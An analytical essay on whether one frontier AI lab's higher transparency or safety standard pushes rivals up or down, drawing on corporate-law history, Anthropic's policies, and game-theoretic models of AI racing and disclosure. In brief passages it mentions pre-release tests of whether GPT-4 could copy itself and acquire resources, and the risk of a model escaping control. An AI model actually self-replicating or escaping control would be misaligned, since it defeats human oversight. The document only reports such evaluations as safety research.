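# Race to the top or race to the bottom in AI transparency: when one lab's higher standard raises its rivals'

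## What the two races are, and what a public lab is

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from the labs themselves. Each lab tests its model before release, decides which results to publish, and writes its own policy on what to do if the tests reveal something dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier labs to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the third version of its own plan. But the rules leave many decisions to the labs, which make them while competing with one another for customers, staff, investment and the technical lead.

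That competition can raise or lower standards. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard because keeping it puts them at a disadvantage to those who don't. In a race to the top, they raise it because they are at a disadvantage if they fail to match a competitor who keeps it. Suppose a thorough round of safety tests takes six weeks. If buyers care only about which model is best this month, a lab that skips the tests gains six weeks of sales, which gives its rivals a reason to skip them too. If large buyers refuse untested models, the lab that tested wins their contracts, and the others have a reason to start testing.

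Low standards can also have causes other than a race. A lab whose managers think the danger is imaginary will test little whatever its rivals do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, thinks this describes much of the industry. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that too many players do not want to slow down and do not believe in the risks, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. By contrast, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. Both descriptions could be right about different labs, but a lab that dislikes the race might change course if its rivals did, while one that enjoys it would not.

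The terms "race to the bottom" and "race to the top" come from an American argument over company law. A company in the United States can take its charter from any state, wherever it does business, and the state collects taxes and fees in return. In 1933 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida tax that rose with the number of shops in a chain. Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, described how one state after another had dropped its limits on the size and powers of companies to avoid losing charters to more lenient states. He called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that because managers choose where to incorporate, states compete by giving them more freedom at the shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied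 in 1977 that managers also have to compete for capital, and that investors charge more for their money when a company's rules leave them exposed. Later scholars credited that article with the idea of a "race to the top", but Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, points out that Winter did not explicitly make that claim there. Winter used the phrase in 1982, and by 1989 he was saying that he felt much surer Cary was wrong than that he himself was right.

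On Ahdieh's reading, the two men hardly disagreed about the states. Winter accepted that states cater to managers, and did not dispute that the legal protection of shareholders was declining. But he argued that managers also competed for shareholders' money, which limited the damage. This carries over to AI fairly well, because the direction of a race depends on whether the people harmed by a low standard can see it and penalize somebody for it. Shareholders can do so by selling their shares or declining to buy them, but the people harmed by a badly tested model may be neither the lab's customers nor its investors. Winter's retreat is also relevant, because disproving a race to the bottom does not establish a race to the top, and standards may just stay where they are.

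### What a lab can raise

Saying that a lab holds itself to a higher standard may mean that it publishes more, puts stronger safeguards on its models, or develops them more slowly. In practice, a lab can do one of these without the others, and Anthropic's record has examples of each.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account in *Core views*, chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between that model and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic did hold back, but only temporarily, and its pace of release depended on where the competition stood.

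In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for some of its models. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block material that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The company describes the burden on its operations as reasonable, and it continued to release models.

Publishing more can speed up AI development. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its research on making models more capable, because it does not want to accelerate progress across the field. A rule that every lab must publish all its research would increase openness, but might well increase the pace of development too. This is one reason to define a transparency standard narrowly, as a rule or custom about what a lab publishes on its models, data, tests, risks and incidents.

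A lab can also disclose more while loosening its promises. The policy Anthropic announced in February 2026 requires it to publish more than before about the risks of its models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day, Karnofsky acknowledged that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but added that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomed the new disclosures but expressed concern that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

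When rivals copy a leading lab, it matters what they copy. Imitating a document is easier than building the safeguards it describes, and probably much easier than giving up months of lead. Rivals could therefore all copy the documents of a high-bar lab, meaning one whose disclosure or safety practice is clearly stricter than theirs, without any of them adopting its caution.

### The documents

The system card is the oldest of the documents in common use. A lab publishes one with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4, a well-known example, showed answers to dangerous requests from an early version and the released version side by side, so that readers could see what the safety training had changed. A system card covers one model, or a small family of models, at the time of release.

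A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September and said it wanted the approach to be "exportable". The core of that version was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a given level of capability, for example enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards, which it labelled by "AI Safety Level". Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly blank, on the grounds that nobody yet knew what such models would require.

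Even a lab that sincerely means to follow its framework can be unsure whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the study was over.

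Partly in response, Anthropic introduced the risk report and published the first one with its 2026 policy. A system card lists what a model can do and how it behaved in tests. A risk report is supposed to connect those results to an argument about how someone could use the model's capabilities to do harm, which protections guard against that, and how much danger is left. Anthropic plans to publish a new one every three to six months, with some passages redacted for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons.

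A lab writes all of these documents about itself. GovAI considers the risk reports valuable but still largely self-reported. The remedy is outside evaluation, either of the model or of the lab's reasoning. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for expert reviewers to see the risk report with few or no redactions and publish their criticism of its reasoning, but only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic announced the policy, its current models did not yet require such a review, but it was running pilots.

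### The claim that safety can spread by competition

Anthropic's company values, listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, include "ignite a race to the top on safety", which it explains as setting the industry's bar for safety and security and driving others to do the same. The argument behind this slogan has several steps, some weaker than others.

Anthropic argued in *Core views* that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A lab that studies safety therefore needs models near the frontier, which gives it a reason to compete. But it has to avoid both speeding up the development of dangerous technology and falling so far behind that its research no longer applies.

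If a lab keeps high standards and still sells a leading product, its rivals can no longer say that safety is unaffordable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that such a lab then influences the others through regulators, people choosing where to work, and to some extent customers. Anthropic's statement of values goes further, asserting that "the market agrees". The company also hoped that its framework would encourage other labs to adopt similar ones, that these would become voluntary industry standards, and that some would be written into law.

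In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky argued that a lab can work out protections that impose so little burden that competitors will adopt them without losing the race. He compared this to campaigns for farm animals, in which advocates who had made slow progress on legislation asked grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs. The pledges came quickly once a few companies had signed, and he estimated that companies kept about half of them, perhaps more. The comparison supports his point about keeping the burden low, but it is weaker evidence for a race to the top, since the pressure came from protesters rather than rival grocers. Karnofsky also told Wiblin that, given his marriage and his job, he is not exactly a neutral party.

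Nobody at Anthropic claims that this mechanism works for every safety measure. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. The company conceded in its 2026 announcement that one firm might be unable to put in place alone the protections it once envisaged for the most capable models. The announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A leading lab cannot show that a safeguard is affordable if it cannot build it. The claim is therefore strongest for measures that one company can adopt by itself at a bearable cost, and publishing documents is the clearest example.

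### Two meanings of "public lab"

"Public" has two unrelated meanings here, and each suggests a different way in which one lab might raise the standard of the rest.

A public company is one whose shares anyone can buy on an exchange, and "public lab" is mainly used in that sense below. A listed lab has to follow securities law, which governs what it must disclose to investors and makes it liable for misleading them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI work are both part of listed companies, Alphabet and Meta. This sense of "public" matters in practice because of Anthropic's share offering. The hope is that a lab with legal duties of disclosure will reveal things that its private rivals then have to match. But securities law is meant to protect investors, and what they need to know may overlap only partly with what matters for safety.

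In the other sense, a public lab is one that a government or public institution funds and directs, like a public university. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model, Apertus, together with its training data and methods, though it was less capable than the strongest commercial models. A state-funded lab has less need to protect sales and could publish what a company would keep secret. But a government that sees AI as a matter of national security could order the lab to publish less.

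Anthropic is a Public Benefit Corporation, a type of company that writes a social purpose into its founding documents. The "public" in that name refers to the social purpose, and a company with this legal form need not be listed on a stock exchange or funded by the state.

### How to tell whether a leader moved its rivals

Labs watch the same events and sell to many of the same customers, so they will often change in similar ways at similar times. To credit a high-bar lab with raising its rivals' standards, three things have to hold:

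1. The rivals changed what they publish, how they protect their models, or how fast they develop them.
2. They changed after the leader did.
3. They changed because of the leader, and would not have done so anyway in response to a law, an incident or a demand that customers were making of every lab.

The causal condition is the hard one to establish, and the old argument over company charters shows both what good evidence for it looks like and how easily one can be misled. Brandeis had good evidence because a state that had followed its rival admitted why. When General Electric sought a charter on New Jersey's easier terms in 1892, New York's governor granted it and wrote that without those concessions the company would have incorporated in New Jersey. But a race can also be mistaken for the cause. Scholars had argued for decades about whether competition from other states was raising or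 lowering standards in Delaware, where most large American companies have their charters. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) argued that the main pressure on Delaware came from the federal government, which takes over the big questions or threatens to. If he is right, much of what looked like a race among states was a response to Washington.

Anthropic's evidence for its own influence falls between these cases. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. If so, the rivals changed after Anthropic did, as they would have if it had influenced them. But Anthropic has an interest in the claim, and the timing alone can't rule out pressure from governments that were asking every lab for the same thing. Better evidence would be a rival's own statement of its reasons, or a rival policy that copied an unusual feature of the leader's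 that no regulator had requested. The test also has to apply when standards fall. If other labs loosen their promises after Anthropic loosened its own, as GovAI fears, that would be influence too.

A leader's practice may also become the model for a law that binds its rivals. The leader has then influenced its rivals, possibly a great deal, but they are complying because the law requires it, so their compliance is not evidence that the market rewards safety.

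## Why one careful lab may not slow its rivals: models of the AI race

Researchers have built several mathematical models of labs racing to develop powerful AI. The models are too simple to predict what any real lab will do, but building one requires researchers to state what a lab gains and loses by going faster. They can then make a single lab more careful and work out how the others would respond. The historical record rarely allows that comparison, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

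These models assume that being careful slows a lab down, and that no customer, investor or regulator rewards it for being careful. They therefore apply better to the more burdensome steps a lab with high standards might take, such as developing more slowly, than to publishing a system card.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) later restated the model. Each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could finish if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

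A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the loss a team suffers from a rival's win. If e is 0.4, a team considers a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster. If e is 1, it considers the two equally bad.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

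The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 because any higher level would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. To overtake a leader at 0.4, the runner-up has to make up a gap of 0.2, so it must cut its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning at that level is worth about 0.2, because disaster follows four times out of five. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.4. That is worth more than the 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake. A lead of 0.4 would allow the leader a safety of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 would allow full safety.

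In this model, a high-bar lab's influence depends on its place in the race. Only the winner's safety affects the outcome, so a lab in second place does not make the world safer just by taking more precautions. It might still help indirectly. If it bound itself to full safety and the leader believed it, the leader could stop guarding against it and measure its lead from the team in third place. The careful lab would then have made its rival safer by removing a threat rather than by setting an example.

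The number of teams also matters, because the average gap between first and second place shrinks as more enter. If teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster and their capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 80% with two teams and 90% with five. Anthropic competes partly because it believes that useful safety research needs models near the frontier. In this model, a safety-minded lab that joins the race adds to the pressure on everyone, and would have to make up for that through benefits the model doesn't include.

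*Racing to the precipice* finds that information also increases the risks, a result that its abstract calls surprising and that is awkward for anyone who favours openness. This is partly because, under the formula, two teams that know they are level have no lead to give up for safety, so the winner's safety falls to zero. The information is about capability, and a team can use it only to adjust its own precautions.

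Bova and colleagues used the model to study a windfall clause, under which labs promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, which lowers e. Suppose labs pledge half of these profits and rate money going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. In the example above, the effective e falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. But in their design the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so one lab can't bring about the improvement by itself.

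### What a racing lab wants in return for a month's delay

The teams in that model choose their safety level once, and the model doesn't include the passage of time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added time to ask how much faster competing labs would develop AI than they would under a common rule. In Gan's model, the race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research.

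A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The danger comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge grows over time and reduces both risks. A lab that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even labs acting together would have no reason to do it.

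Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay removes "the value of a month". Hazards add up over time: 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A lab's hurdle is how high the value of a month must be before the lab accepts the delay. Under a common rule every lab arrives a month later and nobody loses ground, so the only cost is a longer wait for the payoff. The hurdle is then just the discount rate, 0.25% a month. For a racing lab it is

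Nr + κ(N−1)π

where:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest, or how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning. Gan's value is 0.075, at which a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5.
- π is the share of the total value at the end of the race that goes to the winner as a prize. It is 0.5, so half of the value is a prize for commercial leadership and the labs keep the other half whoever wins.

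The first term arises because each lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. A lab that waits a month alone removes a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together, but it bears the full loss from its delay. The month must therefore be worth three times as much to justify the wait, which raises 0.25% to 0.75%.

The second term is the ground the lab loses. Each month it waits, its two rivals become more likely to take the prize, which adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The sum is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The industry as a whole would therefore want a wide range of delays that no single lab would accept.

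In the model, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, extend the time to finish to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. Few governments would be willing to impose such a rule. Gan also considers a rule that can delay the finish by no more than 12 months, which still leaves a 47% risk.

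Gan derived the 7.5% by assuming that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research, then working out how sensitive the contest would have to be to make them do so. The figure therefore doesn't measure how fiercely labs compete. The calculation doesn't show that labs race that fast, but if they do, discounting and the sharing of the hazard can't explain it by themselves.

### When only one lab slows down

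Gan then holds one of the three labs to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the risk if the same limit applied to all three labs.

| Research share of the careful lab | Research share of each rival | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
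| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When the careful lab nearly stops, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

Most of that fall comes from the careful lab's own slowdown rather than its rivals' response. Gan adds up the hazards of the three labs, each with a weight of one third, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost a third of the total. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, the same formula would put the risk at about 61%. Their response therefore accounts for only about four points of the fall.

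When one lab drops back a little, its rivals do not necessarily slow down. Each becomes more likely to win, which has two opposite effects. The contest among them becomes closer, so a month's head start shifts the odds by more, which is a reason to speed up. But each also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. If the labs start out level, the outcome depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps no matter who wins. With N labs, rivals slow down if this ratio is greater than N(N−2) and speed up if it is smaller.

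With two labs the threshold is zero, and if one slows, its rival always slows too. With three labs the threshold is 3, the same as Gan's baseline ratio of prize to stake, so if one lab slows a little, its rivals don't respond. With four labs the threshold is 8, so at that same ratio a lab that slowed a little would make its rivals go slightly faster.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep to the slow pace would not hold either. At that pace a month of delay is worth 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing lab wants, so each would gain by breaking the pledge. A lab that broke it secretly would gain most. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), takes up how quickly the others must detect a secret breach.

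The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are illustrative numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan says they are not estimates of the risk or of any lab's capabilities. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5% to 10%, but they were not asked to assume such a fast race.

Gan therefore repeats the main calculation with a 25% risk at full speed. The racing lab's hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the high-risk case. Both figures are averages, because the share depends on whether one removes the contest or the sharing of the hazard first. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs would choose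 to race at least that fast even with no prize for arriving first. The direction of the result is the same in both cases Gan reports, but its size depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

### If every lab published its capability research

In Gan's model, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule on speed if each published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the frontier for everyone, so the whole industry would share both the benefit of finishing earlier and the added hazard. A lab weighing the two would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. Removing only the contest would reduce research to 0.33% of compute, while full publication would reduce it to 0.06%.

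Gan lists three ways real publication falls short. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start in the meantime. A lab that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race with that part. And foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out, can read the findings too.

The way the model represents sharing is also a problem. Gan assumes that the common frontier advances at the labs' average research share, so three labs that pool their findings move no faster than one of them would alone. Anthropic withholds most of its capability research because it expects publication to speed up every lab, an effect the averaging rules out. The result also requires every lab to publish. If only one did, its rivals would have its findings as well as their own, and the contest between them would continue.

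### Restraint that depends on the rival

Each lab in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race. Real labs watch each other and change course, so a careful lab can make its own slowdown conditional on its rival's. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when this works for two firms that care only about profit.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed g below one. Pacing means keeping in step with this threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further beyond the threshold. A firm's own progress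 raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

Economists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own conduct alone. Which equilibria exist here depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger the firms would run if they raced forever from the safety threshold:

- **Only racing.** If the effective hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), the danger is too small to outweigh the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing together, and lasting restraint is impossible.
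- **Both racing and pacing.** Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, either pattern can sustain itself. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival is certain to race does better to race too.
- **Only pacing.** Above (1−g)α, the danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Universal racing then stops being an equilibrium.

In one example from the middle region, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold and considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace too, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 from temporary restraint and 0.3448 from racing at once, both measured against its initial profit, so it rejects the slowdown over a difference of about 1.5%. The leader's choice depends only on what it expects its rival to do, because the technology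 and its danger are the same in both cases.

In this region a high-bar lab could get its rival to slow down, but probably not by being careful unconditionally. Pacing can rest on the threat that if either firm exceeds the safe speed, both will race forever. A lab that promised to go slowly whatever its rival did would give up that threat. The rival could then race without provoking a response, and in the middle region it would often profit from racing.

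Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But they assume that both firms know how great the danger is, and Karnofsky complained that many in the industry do not believe in the risks. A firm that thought the danger was close to zero would act as if it were in the part of the model where only racing is possible, however dangerous the technology really was.

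Fudenberg and Koh's model is in one respect less favorable to a lone careful lab than Gan's. Gan adds up the danger from every lab, so one that slows down always removes its own part. Fudenberg and Koh let the danger depend only on the most advanced firm, so a lab that drops behind a racing rival loses its lead without reducing the risk. Gan's assumption is closer to the truth if the danger is that a model escapes control, because several labs with similar models provide several opportunities for that to happen. Fudenberg and Koh's is closer if the danger lies in reaching some unknown level of capability, since what matters then is who gets there first.

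### Models that rivals cannot see

A lab usually has a more capable model in-house than the one it sells. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that had agreed to develop no faster than safety advances could then race in secret for the length of the lag. Suppose safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm and the lag is six months. By the time the rival notices, the cheating firm has a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't erase that lead.

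In the middle region, this sets the longest lag at which pacing can hold. Up to that limit, the fear of setting off a race is enough to keep both firms honest. With a longer lag, the secret lead is worth more than the cooperation it destroys, and pacing collapses. (The exact result also requires that the hazard never exceed (1−g)α, however far the firms run ahead.) If the effective hazard is below the middle region, no amount of openness makes pacing possible, and if it is above, pacing survives any lag.

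Fudenberg and Koh start from Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, and they suggest placing an evaluator inside the lab, for example from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Their model probably understates the case for inside evaluators, because it treats an AI system as harmless until its release, and a lab can have an accident with a system it uses only internally.

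Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied a starker race, in which each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and then cannot restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

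Suppose that the news takes a random time to arrive. The firm that stopped loses ground while it waits, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and one possible equilibrium is that both race until disaster strikes. If the news arrives faster, both firms stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go past the safe stopping point by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

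One worked example suggests that monitoring need not be very good. In it, two racing firms would meet with disaster after one unit of time on average, but endless racing is an equilibrium only if news about a rival takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. This result assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational.

Distrust makes matters much worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because neither firm expects the other to follow if it stops. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop together at the start or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and this becomes less likely as trust grows.

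Better monitoring can even do harm. When news travels fast, a firm has more reason to stop first, because its rival will soon respond. But it also loses less by racing on until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, a plan to stop together fails. In the worked example, a firm that gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational can take part in a joint stop when news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. With faster news the joint stop fails, and stopping becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.6. The effect is narrow. With the other numbers unchanged, it disappears once each firm gives the other more than about a 12% chance of being rational.

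It matters more whether a powerful model remains dangerous after development stops. If it does, stopping reduces the danger less, and a firm's decision depends on how fast the risk is growing, not how high it already is. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race. Firms that already face a high chance of ruin have less future to protect.

### Capability, safety effort and safety findings

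Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less safe, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can help firms hold back. The main difference is that teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. A team that learns it is level with a rival can cut its precautions, but it cannot later reward or punish the rival. When firms can respond to each other, each needs to know how far the other has got so that it can make its own restraint depend on what the other does.

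A different kind of openness helps in each of the three 2026 models. Gan's result requires labs to publish their findings, which would let rivals build the same models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a rival needs to know only how advanced a lab's internal models are, and an outside evaluator could report that without revealing how the lab built them. In *Racing to Ruin*, it is enough for a firm to know whether the other has stopped. A system card helps little in any of these cases, because a lab publishes it with the finished model, when the lag is over.

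Disclosing that a lab spends a lot on safety does not change what its rivals gain by going faster. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% reduces the risk from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research. With a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, to reduce danger without slowing the race.

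None of the models includes a lab that publishes what it has learned about making AI safe. The closest case is Gan's calculation of the effect of more productive safety research. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. The labs then race faster because the race is less dangerous, which raises the risk to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the improvement. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain. If publishing safety findings speeds up that progress, they are the kind of disclosure that a high-bar lab has most reason to make alone, because rivals can use them without learning how to build a more capable model.

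## When silence costs more than disclosure

The race models assume that nobody rewards a lab for being careful. If some buyers do prefer a safer model, a lab with good test results has a reason to publish them. Buyers may then read its rivals' silence as bad news, which can lead all but the worst labs to disclose. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Unravelling can happen without a law or a leader, as long as buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

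Suppose each lab's model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and only that lab knows the score. Buyers pay an amount equal to the score they expect a model to have, so a model they know scores 70 sells for 70. A lab can publish its score for free or keep it secret, but it can't lie about it.

If every lab keeps quiet, buyers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, 50, for each. A lab that scores 70 would get 20 more by publishing, and every other lab above 50 would gain too. Once those labs publish, buyers can infer that the silent ones are all below 50 and pay them only 25. Labs between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish, which lowers the price of a silent lab's model to 12.5. This continues until every lab except one that scores 0 has a reason to publish. In practice, a lab that can follow this reasoning publishes at the start instead of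 waiting for each round.

This is a race to the top in disclosure, since each lab that publishes its score makes silence more damaging for labs with lower scores. Disclosure alone doesn't make any model safer. A lab that scored 30 before publishing still scores 30 afterward, and it will improve only if the higher price it could charge for a safer model exceeds the cost of the safety work.

### Why some labs stay silent

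Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure can stop the process. A firm may have to pay someone to verify its information, or may be harmed by how competitors and regulators use it. Suppose publishing costs 10, and labs below some cutoff stay silent. Buyers pay those labs their average score, which is half the cutoff. A lab at the cutoff gets the same amount either way, so the cutoff minus 10 equals half the cutoff, and the cutoff is 20. A lab that scores 19 is well above the silent labs' average of 10, but it stays silent because it would have only 9 left after publishing.

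If a leading lab's standard format cuts the cost for everyone to 2, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 4.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a different obstacle, that a firm may not have the information and can't prove that it doesn't. Suppose publishing is free, but a quarter of labs have never run the relevant test. Labs with bad results can pass as untested, so any tested lab that scores below about 33 will stay silent. If only one lab in 25 is untested, the cutoff is about 17. A lab's claim not to know is easy to believe in AI, where even an expensive trial can leave a lab unsure what its model can do, as Anthropic's biology study did. In Dye's model, chance decides who has the information, but a real lab can choose not to run a test.

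The argument also depends on buyers inferring bad news from silence, and they may not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the responding players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

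Suppose half the buyers value a silent lab at the overall average of 50, while the other half reason correctly. With a disclosure cost of 10, the cutoff for publishing rises from 20 to about 47. A silent lab then gets about 37 on average, because the buyers who reason correctly pay about 23 and the others pay 50. A lab that scores 47 would also have about 37 left after paying the disclosure cost.

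In general, if publishing costs c and a share s of buyers are trusting, the cutoff is 2(c + 50s)/(1 + s). Some values are:

| Cost of publishing | Share of trusting buyers | Labs below this score stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 20 |
| 2 | none | 4 |
| 10 | half | 47 |
| 2 | half | 36 |
| 10 | a quarter | 36 |
| 0 | half | 33 |

When half the buyers are trusting, a third of labs stay silent even if publishing is free. In that market, cutting the cost of publishing from 10 to 2 has the same effect as halving the number of trusting buyers.

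### When buyers can't see the cost

In these examples buyers know exactly what it costs a lab to publish. A real lab might have a customer contract that forbids disclosure, or a method that competitors could easily copy, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was silent for one of these reasons or because of an embarrassing result. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives each firm a cost that only it knows, and shows that Verrecchia's and Dye's models are special cases. If every firm has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, since a firm without the information is in the same position as one with an infinite cost.

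Buyers can infer less from a lab's silence when they don't know what publishing would cost it. Suppose publishing costs half the labs nothing and the other half 20, so that the average is still 10, and all buyers reason correctly. The labs with no cost then publish if they score above about 14, and the others if they score above about 34. Overall, 24% of labs stay silent, compared with 20% when every lab had a cost of 10. A lab that scores 30 may stay silent while one that scores 15 publishes, so buyers who assume every silent lab is worse than every open one will sometimes be wrong. Bertomeu and colleagues find that greater uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure in this way when costs are low or when firms differ a lot in quality.

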